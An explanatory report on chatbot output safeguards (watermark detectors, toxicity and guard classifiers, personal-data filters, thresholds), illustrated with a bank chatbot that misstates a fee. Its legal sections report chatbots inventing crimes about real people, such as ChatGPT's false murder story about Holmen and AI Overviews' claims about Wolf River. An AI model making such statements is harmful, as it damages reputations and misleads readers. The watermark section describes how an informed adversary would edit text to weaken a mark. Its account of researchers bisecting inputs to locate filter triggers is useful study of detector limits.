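A detected mark shows that a particular company's model was probably involved in producing the text. Anthropic says its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the mark, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose the words. The mark doesn't identify the author or establish who is legally responsible for the text.

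The absence of a mark shows even less. The text may be too short for the detector to find a mark, or somebody may have rewritten it. It may also come from another company's model, whose mark the detector can't read.

A watermark also doesn't show that the text is unchanged since the model wrote it, because developers want watermarks to survive editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-token text in which every token is green and each green list contains half the vocabulary. Someone who knows the lists changes 200 tokens in the way that most weakens the watermark. Each change can stop two tokens from being green, the changed one and the one after it, so 600 green tokens remain. The score is still about 6.3, well above the threshold of 4.

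Changing one figure in a letter has almost no effect on a watermark detector's result. If a clerk mistypes "$10" as "$100" while copying a chatbot's answer into a letter, the detector will still attribute the letter to the model. Anthropic warns users that people may modify marked content or combine it with other material.

To reveal edits to watermarked text, Feng and colleagues propose giving every token two hidden signals with separate keys. The first signal depends only on the preceding token, so an edit damages it only locally. The second depends on all the text so far, so changing one word disrupts it from that point on. If both signals are strong, the detector reports that the text is intact. If only the first is strong, it reports tampering, and if the first is weak, it reports no watermark.

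In tests with two small models, this method detected altered text at a rate more than 66 percentage points higher than the best single-signal watermark. It would help someone check whether a quotation from a chatbot is exact. But an "intact" result means only that nobody has changed the words since the model wrote them.

### How marks help readers and fact-checkers

People find it increasingly hard to tell machine-written text from human writing, and the European Commission links this to misinformation, fraud and impersonation. Suppose a newspaper gets 300 letters, apparently from residents, opposing the same building project. If most of them carry the same AI company's watermark, the editor has good reason to ask who sent them, though the senders may be real residents who used a chatbot to tidy up their letters.

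A watermark can also help a fact-checker decide what to check. A confident tone in watermarked text is poor evidence that its author knew the subject, so the fact-checker can go straight to comparing the names, figures and quotations with a source. A person or another tool still has to make that comparison.

The alternative to watermarking is software that guesses from a text's style whether a machine wrote it. Dathathri and colleagues say such detectors are inconsistent and may wrongly flag text by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. A watermark detector looks for a pattern that the provider deliberately put in the text, so its false-alarm rate is much easier to calculate and control. But its coverage is limited. T. J. Thomson, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that checking text would remain "piecemeal" until tools could detect marks across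 platforms.

Some readers may take a watermark as a sign of approval, and others may dismiss correct text because a machine wrote it.

### What the detector says about the fee

The chatbot's reply, "Thanks for asking! A checking account with us has no fees", has about 13 tokens. If each green list holds half the vocabulary, the score is only 3.6 even when all 13 tokens are green, which is below the threshold of 4. If each list holds a quarter, 10 of the 13 must be green to reach the threshold. At the 40% rate of the earlier example, about five would be green, for a score of 1.1. The detector would most likely report no watermark, although the software had added one. Claude's detector uses different scores, but Anthropic gives the same warning about short passages.

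Now suppose the chatbot adds details about cards and opening hours, so the reply grows to 200 tokens, 80 of them green. The score is 4.9, and the detector correctly reports that a machine probably wrote the text, but the price given to the customer is still wrong.

If an employee then corrects "has no fees" to "costs $10 a month", the score falls to about 4.1 at worst, so the detector's result doesn't change. Feng and colleagues' detector would probably detect the correction, because it comes near the start of the text. It would report the false version as intact and the corrected one as tampered with.

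## Toxicity and harmful-content scanning

Unlike a watermark detector, a toxicity scanner has to consider what a text means. A good one will flag "I'm going to kill him" but not "this heat is killing me". It can still miss a wrong price, because developers train it to find the harms on a written list, and few entries on the published lists concern false statements.

### From a list of harms to a score

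Developers first list the categories of harmful content and define each one, so that everyone who labels examples applies the same rules. OpenAI's moderation service has 13 categories, according to *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in the documentation of the software company Mozilla.ai. They cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity, with separate categories for cases such as threats and sexual content about minors, but none covers false statements.

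The next step is to collect examples and label them. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes data that combines real text without identifying details, labels from experts, and artificial examples made for particular purposes. OpenAI also uses active learning, in which software selects examples for people to label. It selects those that should improve the model most, typically the ones the model classifies with the least confidence.

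During training, the software gives the model an example, compares the model's scores with the label and adjusts the model slightly to bring its scores closer to the label. After many adjustments, the model can score new text, usually with one number per category.

The training labels determine what a toxicity classifier learns to tell apart. A correct price and a wrong price for a checking account would both carry the label "harmless", so more training data of the same kind would only make their scores more alike.

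### Word lists, small classifiers and language models

The simplest scanner flags any text that contains a word on a list, whatever the context. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested two such lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. They also tested two small classifiers, one of them trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. Such a classifier processes all the words in a text together, so it can flag abuse that contains no slur.

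Many newer scanners are language models used as judges. The prompt for Meta's version, Llama Guard, contains a list of harm categories and the conversation. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that apply. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains that developers can use the probability that the first word will be "unsafe" as a score. Developers can also rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. To make a similar change to a small classifier, they would normally have to retrain it.

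Four of these models come up repeatedly in recent tests:

- **Llama Guard 4** handles text and images and has 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* (2025) gives its release date as 29 April 2025.
- **ShieldGemma**, from Google, comes in several sizes. Its policy covers only four types of harm.
- **Qwen3Guard**, from Alibaba, adds a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the context or on the company's policy.
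- **omni-moderation-latest** is the model behind OpenAI's free service. OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it is more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English.

### Microsoft's four categories

Microsoft's documentation defines four levels of severity for each of the four harms in its default filters. A text at the lowest level, "safe", may contain words related to the harm in a setting such as news, medicine or education. The table gives examples for the other three levels.

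| Severity | Hate | Sexual content | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Stereotypes and prejudiced opinions; slurs quoted in research | Sex scenes in fiction that are not very graphic | Violent scenes in fiction that do not glorify violence | A fictional character who plans suicide; a person asking for professional help |
| Medium | Insults, bullying and dehumanising language | Explicit descriptions of sexual activity | Graphic violence, threats and instructions for attacks | Self-injury presented as a solution to a problem |
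| High | Calls for violence against a group; praise of Nazi symbols | Sexual abuse and exploitation | Terrorist propaganda and recruitment | Instructions for suicide, or praise of it |

Severity rises as a text becomes more explicit, attacks people more directly or endorses the harm. Violent words alone don't make a text unsafe. Microsoft's example of a safe text in the violence category is "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!"

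In its hate category, Microsoft rates texts that deny well-documented atrocities, such as the Holocaust or enslavement, as medium severity. The category covers attacks on people because of their race, religion or similar characteristics, so it includes these denials because they harm such people, rather than because they are false. A text that gave the wrong year for the Battle of Hastings would count as safe under Microsoft's definitions.

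An accurate text about the Holocaust can reach the same severity as a denial. In its violence category, Microsoft rates historical references to genocide and the Holocaust "without endorsement or glorification" as medium severity. The default filters act at medium, so they could block both the denial and an accurate account. But the safe level includes violent terms in historical and educational contexts. A developer who builds a history tutor can't tell from these definitions which level will apply and has to test the filter.

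### The entries that mention falsehood

Two of Llama Guard 4's 14 categories explicitly depend on whether a statement is true. Meta defines defamation as responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". The elections category covers incorrect information about how voting works, including when and where to vote. The specialised advice category, which might seem relevant to a bank, covers financial, medical and legal advice whether the advice is right or wrong.

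Suppose a town council's chatbot writes "Polling stations close at 9 p.m." Whether this breaks the elections rule depends on when they close in that town, but the classifier's only input is the conversation, and its general knowledge is unlikely to include the local closing time. It can only respond to features that the text shares with flagged examples, such as an accusation against a named politician. As a result, it will flag some true accusations and miss false statements written in a neutral tone.

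Meta acknowledges that detecting defamation and election-related harms may require up-to-date factual knowledge. It recommends "more complex systems" for uses where these harms matter a lot, and calls Llama Guard 4 a good baseline for general use.

Adding a defamation category to Llama Guard seems to have made it flag more requests for articles based on false claims. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) turned claims that fact-checkers had found to be false into 440 requests for articles, then swapped in people and places from 195 countries and ran the requests in eight languages. In English, the first version of Llama Guard flagged 4.2% of the requests, the second 6.1% and the third 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to the defamation label, which the third version introduced.

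Many of the other requests didn't fit any category. One was for an article claiming that full-time jobs had fallen throughout Joe Biden's presidency. The claim is misleading, but it isn't about an individual or about how to vote. Khan and colleagues found the same gap for false claims about public health, policies and institutions.

Even the 42.6% is weak evidence that the guard can recognise a falsehood, because all the requests were based on false claims. A guard that flagged every damaging story about a politician, true or false, would have scored well. The test also covered requests for false articles, which are a different problem from the mistakes a chatbot makes when answering an honest question.

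### How often the scanners are right

In Meta's own test on English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful ones and flagged 11% of the harmless ones. Both figures are equally weighted averages over 13 categories, including hard ones such as defamation.

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran many scanners on the same texts. The set combines seven existing benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, roughly half of them harmful. Six of the models were general-purpose language models, which Hu asked to choose between flagging a text and letting it through. They made very different errors:

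| Model used as a judge | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8% | 27% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54% | 10% |
| gpt-5.4-mini (for comparison) | 19% | 10% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B passed the sentence "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which contains no slur. OLMo-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B also sometimes switched from flagging too much to flagging too little, or the reverse, when Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag".

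Hu also tested four models trained specifically as guards. All four raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, whose false-alarm rate averaged 33% on the same items. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Much of ShieldGemma's miss rate came from its short list of harms, which omits harms that some of the benchmarks cover.

A newer version isn't always better. Meta reports that Llama Guard 4 matches or beats Llama Guard 3 overall. *RealGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports slightly lower F1 scores for Llama Guard 4 than for Llama Guard 3, 64.4 against 65.1 on answers and 65.5 against 68.8 on requests. F1 combines recall and precision into one number with a maximum of 100.

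In the same comparison, Qwen3Guard's score depended on whether the researchers counted its middle label, "controversial", as safe or unsafe. On requests, the largest version scored 83.7 when they counted it as safe and 76.5 when they counted it as unsafe. On answers, counting it as unsafe gave the higher score, 81.3 compared with 79.1. A company that uses the same rule for both will lose some accuracy on one of them.

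Most scanners are weaker outside the major languages. Llama Guard 4's recall drops from 69% in English to an average of 43% in seven other languages, including French, Hindi and Thai. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others. In the test by Khan and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 flagged 50.3% of requests in Urdu but only 9.1% of the same requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

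None of these figures gives the error rate for a bank's chatbot, because benchmarks contain many borderline texts and most questions to a bank are clear-cut. In a 2024 test reported in *Evaluating Bard Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Vision Against Student Performance*, Google's safety ratings put the chance of dangerous content at "negligible" for all 1,026 medical exam questions that received a rating.

### Why two scanners disagree

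Stranisci and colleagues compared their four filters, which developers use to clean training data, with three guards of similar size: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, a model from academic researchers. They took about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and selected sentences from those that mentioned gender or regional origin. Each system then judged the sentences, about 308,000 of them, one at a time.

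To measure agreement, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters because most sentences are harmless, so two scanners that rarely flag anything will agree most of the time even if they flag different sentences.

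Two linguistics students reviewed the same 500 texts from the study and decided which ones they would remove. They agreed on 85%, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Two people who each keep five texts out of six at random will agree on about 72%. The students' agreement was 13 percentage points above that, out of a possible 28, and 13/28 is 0.46.

MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.604, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. A company that replaced one guard with another could therefore block quite different texts.

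Some of this disagreement arises because the guards use different lists of unsafe content, so two guards can disagree even when each applies its own rules correctly. Among sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, 69% of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. Three-quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the way a text represents people, and almost a quarter of Qwen3Guard's concerned politically sensitive topics.

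The guards also partly agreed with the crude list of sexual words, with a kappa of about 0.5 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, Llama Guard classified 38% of those mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 22% of those mentioning cisgender people. Stranisci and colleagues argue that such systems remove harmless mentions of marginalised groups.

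The students would have kept 91.3% of the texts that the guards flagged. This figure doesn't estimate the everyday rate of false alarms, because the researchers deliberately chose many texts on which the systems disagreed. The texts were also isolated sentences from the web, and two students are a small panel.

### Accurate text blocked for its subject

A scanner that responds to a text's subject can block a correct answer. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, JDA (2026) describes an agent that a forensic engineering firm built on Microsoft's platform to search its records of workplace accidents. When employees asked about forklift cases, the violence filter blocked the response. The descriptions were factual, and JDA said they also appeared in court records and insurance claims.

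A Microsoft moderator replied that this was expected behaviour, because the filter reacts to factual descriptions of injuries whatever their intent or tone. JDA had set every category to "low", which may have made the filter flag more text. In its documentation, Microsoft calls low the "least restrictive" setting but also says it flags everything from low severity upward, which would make it the strictest.

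The moderator suggested summarising the records before they reached the agent, or describing causes and outcomes more abstractly. This might get more answers past the filter, but a firm that investigates accidents needs the details, and a summary can introduce errors.

Scanners can also block harmless medical questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested four scanners on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical exam. The smallest Llama Guard 3 blocked 7.4%, a small ShieldGemma 5.3%, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.8% and OpenAI's model 0.2%. The paper's appendix gives different figures for two of the four, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The questions Llama Guard blocked included one about which drugs relieve severe breathing distress in dying patients and another about how intensive-care staff can prevent sedatives from suppressing a patient's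 breathing.

A single word may cause a false positive. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dated April 2026, reports that "elimination" in a maths query triggered the self-harm and violence categories.

Some providers also block historical content for what look like political reasons. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), researchers had models play a guessing game with up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs in one request. Two Chinese providers, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected the largest requests without saying which paragraph caused the rejection. The researchers repeatedly split the set and resubmitted the parts until they found three paragraphs that triggered rejections, which were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, a Chinese intellectual purged in the 1950s and a Hong Kong activist.

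The activist's paragraph passed Z.ai's filter after the researchers deleted one sentence. That sentence mentioned both his detention and an accusation involving prostitutes, so either could have caused the block. The other two paragraphs contained nothing like that accusation, so a political rule more likely explains why they were blocked.

*SeekerGym* (2026) reports a similar pattern at Alibaba Cloud, whose filter blocked every attempt to work with the Wikipedia articles on Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng. Almost 98% of the blocks in that test involved Chinese history.

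### The providers' answer

Providers generally describe these scanners as tools for finding harm. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to use its moderation models to "detect harmful content". The Microsoft moderator called the forklift case an example of a common tension that arises when a firm applies "consumer-grade safety models" to professional work. In IBM's OneShield, DeLuca and colleagues use a separate detector for fact-checking.

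This defence is fair. A harm filter shouldn't be faulted for missing errors it wasn't built to detect, and a hate classifier also used to judge facts without any sources would probably do both jobs badly. The defence fails when a company advertises a harm filter as a check on factuality, as the Polish models' developers did with Guard.

Harmful-content scanners should still detect harm well. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) points out that a fixed list of categories and a limited set of labelled examples restrict what these classifiers can find. Developers can add categories and examples, which should help scanners detect harms such as threats but not errors such as wrong prices.

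### The scan of the bank's answer

OpenAI's model should give 13 scores close to zero to the chatbot's reply that a checking account "has no fees". If the developer has requested the scores along with the answer, OpenAI leaves it to the application to decide what to do with them, and scores this low give it no reason to act. Microsoft's filters should rate the reply as safe in all four categories, and they always let text with that rating through.

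Llama Guard should also output "safe", because the reply defames nobody and is not about an election. It might conceivably classify a statement about fees as specialised financial advice, but then it would presumably also flag "A checking account costs $10 a month".

When the first charge arrives, the customer may write back, "You idiots, you charged me $10!" That message is accurate, but it would probably score higher for toxicity than the chatbot's false answer. Microsoft gives a similar insult, "I hate you! You are so stupid," as an example of low-severity hate.

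## Filtering personal data

A toxicity scanner scores a whole text, while a personal-data filter looks for particular strings in it. Two examples are Microsoft's Presidio, a free tool that developers run themselves, and the sensitive-information filter on Amazon's Bedrock. Both find strings that identify people but don't check whether the statements about those people are true.

### How a filter finds a number or a name

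According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, Presidio runs a set of recognisers over a text, each looking for one or more types of personal data. For data with a regular format, a recogniser uses a pattern. The pattern for a US Social Security number, for example, might be three digits, a dash, two digits, a dash and four digits.

Patterns alone raise many false alarms. Microsoft points out that a driver's licence number could be any nine-digit number. PDF Tools, which sells redaction software, says its product can also check a match's format, test its checksum and raise its score if certain words appear nearby.

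A checksum is a calculation that catches mistyped numbers. Payment cards use one called the Luhn test, which works like this for the short number 47381:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit. Here the 8 becomes 16 and the 7 becomes 14.
2. Subtract 9 from any result above 9. The 16 becomes 7 and the 14 becomes 5.
3. Add up all the digits, using the new values: 4 + 5 + 3 + 7 + 1 = 20.
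4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10, so 47381 passes.

If somebody types 47391 instead, the total is 22 and the number fails. About one random number in ten passes, so the test removes roughly 90% of accidental matches. Canadian social insurance numbers use the same test. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* gives 123-456-789 as an example of the format, but its total is 47, so it isn't valid.

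A card number that passes the checksum is well formed, but it may be the wrong one. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer another customer's card number, the number will pass.

Names have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text marks words as people, places or organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can treat "Rose" as a name in "Rose called about her account" but not in "Rose petals covered the floor".

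Presidio also looks for context words. Ten digits are more likely to be a phone number if "phone" appears just before them, so the software raises the score of that match. By default, it can use only single words as context.

Each Presidio result has a type, a start and end position, and a score. *Hardening x402*, a 2026 paper on payments by AI agents, reports that a pattern recogniser returns 0.85 or 1.0, depending on the checksum, while the score for a name comes from the language model's confidence. These scores are rules of thumb, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such matches are personal data. Presidio discards any match that scores below the developer's threshold.

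Amazon's filter uses a machine-learning model to detect its 31 built-in types of personal data. AWS recommends giving the filter full sentences instead of single words or short phrases, because the same string of digits might be a user ID in one text and an encryption key in another.

### Masking, replacing and blocking

For each type of data, an AWS customer chooses whether the filter blocks the whole text, masks the item or just reports it. Masking turns "Jane Doe" into "{NAME}". Presidio replaces the item with a placeholder that the developer chooses.

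The protection has gaps even when the filter recognises the data. Amazon's filter doesn't check what a model sends to other software. If an agent passes a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file, the address goes into the file unmasked. If a developer logs requests, the log also contains the unmasked text.

### How accurate the filters are

Filters do best on data with a regular format, though results vary a lot between products. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four detectors on 1,773 hand-labelled documents from a collection of 400,000. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon Comprehend 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Comprehend is a separate product from the Bedrock filter, so its result is only a rough guide to the filter's performance.

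The researchers had hoped to avoid reading the whole collection, but decided that none of the four detectors was good enough and labelled the documents by hand. Seven of the 11 sensitive types they were looking for could not be detected by any of the four.

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that Presidio found every email address in two datasets with no false positives. Presidio was nearly as accurate on phone numbers if those labeled as the wrong type counted as found. Its recall and precision for locations were only 52% to 62%, so it missed at least 38% of them. It also masked many words that it mislabeled as people's names.

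Dates of birth are another weak point. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a precision of 51% for Presidio, because its recogniser flags every date, not just dates of birth. The researchers were comparing Presidio with their own tool, which did better. This could be a nuisance for the bank, because a filter that masks all dates would also hide payment due dates.

Presidio did far worse in *PIIBench* (2026), which combines several existing datasets. Its F1 score was the best of the systems tested, at only 14 out of 100, and it found none of the 23 credit card numbers. The benchmark counts a detection as correct only if the exact string and the type are right. It also includes types that most detectors don't look for. The most common one, financial entities, accounted for 873 items, and all but one system scored zero on it.

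The low total is therefore partly due to a mismatch between the tools and the test, but that doesn't explain the result for card numbers, because Presidio has a recogniser for them. Test data often contains invented card numbers, most of which would fail the Luhn checksum, and Presidio may have rejected them for that reason.

*REDACT* (2026) compares detectors across 25 languages and 51 types of data. Presidio had the lowest F1 score in every language, and two detectors based on large language models had the highest. Presidio scored close to zero on the data that Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats as especially sensitive, such as health, religion and political opinions. Such information often has no fixed format. For example, "She can't eat until sunset this month" suggests a person's religion without naming it.

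However, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* cites another 2026 study in which large language models did worse on Social Security numbers than a simple pattern-based method.

Most of these tests use texts chosen because they contain personal data, but most chatbot messages contain little or none. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark results can still flag many harmless conversations. It therefore compares recall at settings where each detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary chats. The researchers' own model had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons when they used their own definitions of personal data, but in 9 of 14 when they used the benchmarks' original labels.

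### Why names and indirect clues are harder

Card numbers have a recognisable format, but a name can also be an ordinary word or part of something else. Amazon's filter deliberately treats "John Doe Organization" as an organisation and "Jane Doe Street" as part of an address. That is sensible, but it could let through "Jane Doe Plumbing is bankrupt", which contains the owner's name.

Indirect identification is even harder to detect. Presidio looks for strings that, by Microsoft's definition, can directly identify an individual. The phrase "the dentist in Millbrook who has twin boys" contains no such string, but in a small town it may describe only one person. A filter cannot tell from the text how many dentists live there or how many of them have twins.

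Filters also capture little about how a string relates to a person. The four detectors in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* can't distinguish a home address from an employer's, although publishing a home address is usually much more intrusive. IBM's OneShield uses context to score how sensitive each item is, but it still starts by picking out individual strings, so it would presumably miss the dentist too.

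### An accusation against a named person

Suppose a chatbot writes this about an innocent woman: "Jane Doe, the treasurer of the Millbrook garden club, stole $4,000 from it in 2019."

If the developer masks names, the reader sees "{NAME}, the treasurer of the Millbrook garden club, stole $4,000 from it in 2019." Members of the club will still know who is meant, and a later fact check will lack the name it needs. If the developer blocks names, the reader sees a prepared message instead. If the developer leaves the name filter off, the reader sees the full accusation.

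Replacing "stole $4,000 from it" with "gave $4,000 to it" should not change what the filter does at any setting, because the filter reacts to the name. DeLuca and colleagues describe the output of OneShield's personal-data detector as a list of pairs, each containing a piece of text and its type. For both sentences, the list would contain "Jane Doe" and the type "name", but nothing about whether she stole the money.

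Blocking names prevents some false accusations from reaching readers, but it also blocks true and harmless statements about people. It is therefore of little use to a company whose chatbot answers questions about politicians, authors or its own staff.

### The duty to keep personal data accurate

European law requires personal data to be accurate, which the filter does not check. Under Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must also be kept up to date where necessary, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT.

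The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth. The complaint didn't name him, but Fortune (2024) reported that he was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. When Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, the company said this was impossible. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it could only block the data on certain prompts, which would hide the date without correcting it, much as a personal-data filter would. noyb argues that hiding the data isn't enough, because the GDPR also applies to data that a company keeps internally.

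noyb filed the complaint in Austria, but OpenAI's main European base is in Ireland. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a page that tracks the case, shows that it reached a complaints unit at the Irish Data Protection Commission in January 2025. It was still pending that December.

The second, much more serious complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Masking his name would have left those details in place, so people who knew the family might still have recognised him.

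noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It wants OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. OpenAI shows users a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb says a disclaimer can't remove a legal duty. OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding online search.

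noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer once it began searching the web for information about people. So better source material seems to have fixed the answer, without any filter on his name. noyb's remaining objection is that the false information may still be somewhere in the model or its data. The Irish authority now leads this case as well, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

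### Defamation suits

People can also sue over false statements that damage their reputation. US law usually requires them to show that the defendant was at least negligent. Public figures have to prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine US suits over AI output by June 2026.

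In May 2025, OpenAI won one of the earliest defamation suits over a chatbot's output, brought in Georgia by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and it falsely linked Walters to embezzlement. Riehl was suspicious and established within 90 minutes that the claim was false.

The court gave three independent reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He had also admitted that he suffered no actual damage.

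OpenAI's defence relied on its warnings and on its efforts to reduce errors, which its expert called industry-leading. Walters argued that releasing a model known to make things up was itself negligent. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the court's reply that this would make even the most careful developer liable for any mistake. Goldman thinks the case was too weak to settle much, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to prevent liability, suits like this one will fail.

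Tedone (2026), a lawyer who reviewed the case a year later, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI more. She mentions no appeal.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case against Google. In 2024 Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. In *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the company says that there was no such suit and that none of the four sources Google cited supported the claim. One source was the attorney general's announcement, which named ten parties but not Wolf River.

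A personal-data filter would not have helped here, because Wolf River is a company. A grounding check might have helped, since the summary already came with its sources.

Wolf River also has evidence of financial loss, including a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading Google's statements. It has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google moved the case to federal court after the deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026, and it appears to still be there. The ruling decided only which court should hear the case and did not address Google's defence of the summary.

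That defence may resemble Google's arguments in other cases. In Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its chatbots accusing him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google doesn't contend that the statements are true. It argues that Starbuck hasn't shown who received them, that he suffered damage or that Google acted with actual malice.

Starbuck's complaint relies partly on the AI's own output, which allegedly put the number of users who had received false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google replied that this "admission" was unreliable. Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July, but a judge has to accept a complaint's factual claims at that stage, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google is liable.

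In Illinois, James Keene alleges that AI Overviews kept showing the claim that he was serving a life sentence long after he told Google it was wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of his case proceed in September and that he filed an amended complaint in October.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims in AI Overviews, with a possible fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*). Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor, a reporter for the broadcaster DW, the court rejected this because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. The ruling is not final, and Google said in June that it would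 appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*).

The Georgia and Munich courts gave very different weight to what users know about AI, but the facts also differed. Riehl had read repeated warnings and didn't believe the answer, whereas an AI Overview appears in ordinary search results, where many people may read it without questioning it.

### The filter's verdict on the bank's answer

The chatbot's reply about the checking account contains no personal data, so Amazon's filter should find nothing in it.

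If the chatbot had addressed the customer by name, it might have written "Thanks for asking, Jane Doe! A checking account with us has no fees." With masking on, the customer would get "Thanks for asking, {NAME}! A checking account with us has no fees." The filter would have correctly removed her name but left the false claim about fees.

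## Risk scores and thresholds

Toxicity scanners and most personal-data filters score a text, but the score has no effect until a developer decides what the software should do with it. That decision determines how many harmful answers reach customers and how many acceptable ones the software blocks. A bank can choose its thresholds carefully and still send out a wrong price, because the scores measure harm rather than accuracy.

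### From a score to an action

Software can pass a scored answer, annotate it, escalate it to a person or block it. An annotated answer still reaches the customer, but the application gets a record of what the check found. A bank might pass answers that score below 0.3, annotate those from 0.3 to 0.6, escalate those from 0.6 to 0.9 and block the rest.

The providers' own settings are simpler. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* lists two actions, "Block" and "Detect (no action)", and Microsoft similarly offers blocking or annotating. Neither provider lists escalation, so a bank that wants people to review doubtful answers has to write code that reads the annotations and forwards the text.

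According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, a filter that blocks a response deletes the text and gives the model no feedback. The model can't correct the answer unless the application asks it to try again.

### A cut-off on the classifier's score

The simplest design compares the classifier's score with a fixed level. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes one with four levels of confidence, from "none" to "high". The classifier might rate a sentence as hate with high confidence, violence with medium confidence and an insult with low confidence. If the developer has set every filter to medium strength, only the hate and violence filters block it.

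Like Presidio's scores, risk scores are not necessarily probabilities. A reply in the Microsoft support thread *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* warns developers not to read the scores from OpenAI's moderation service as probabilities. A score of 0.9 might be right nine times in ten on one kind of text and only half the time on another, so a developer has to test a threshold on real answers.

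Google's sample code shows how much the result can vary. It prompts Gemini to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things someone might say to the universe after stubbing a toe. In one sample output, the harassment score is 0.72 and the filter, at its strictest setting, blocks the answer. In another, from code that specifies a different Gemini model, the score for the same request is 0.0003 and the answer passes. Google defines harassment as abuse aimed at another individual, so the block was probably a false alarm.

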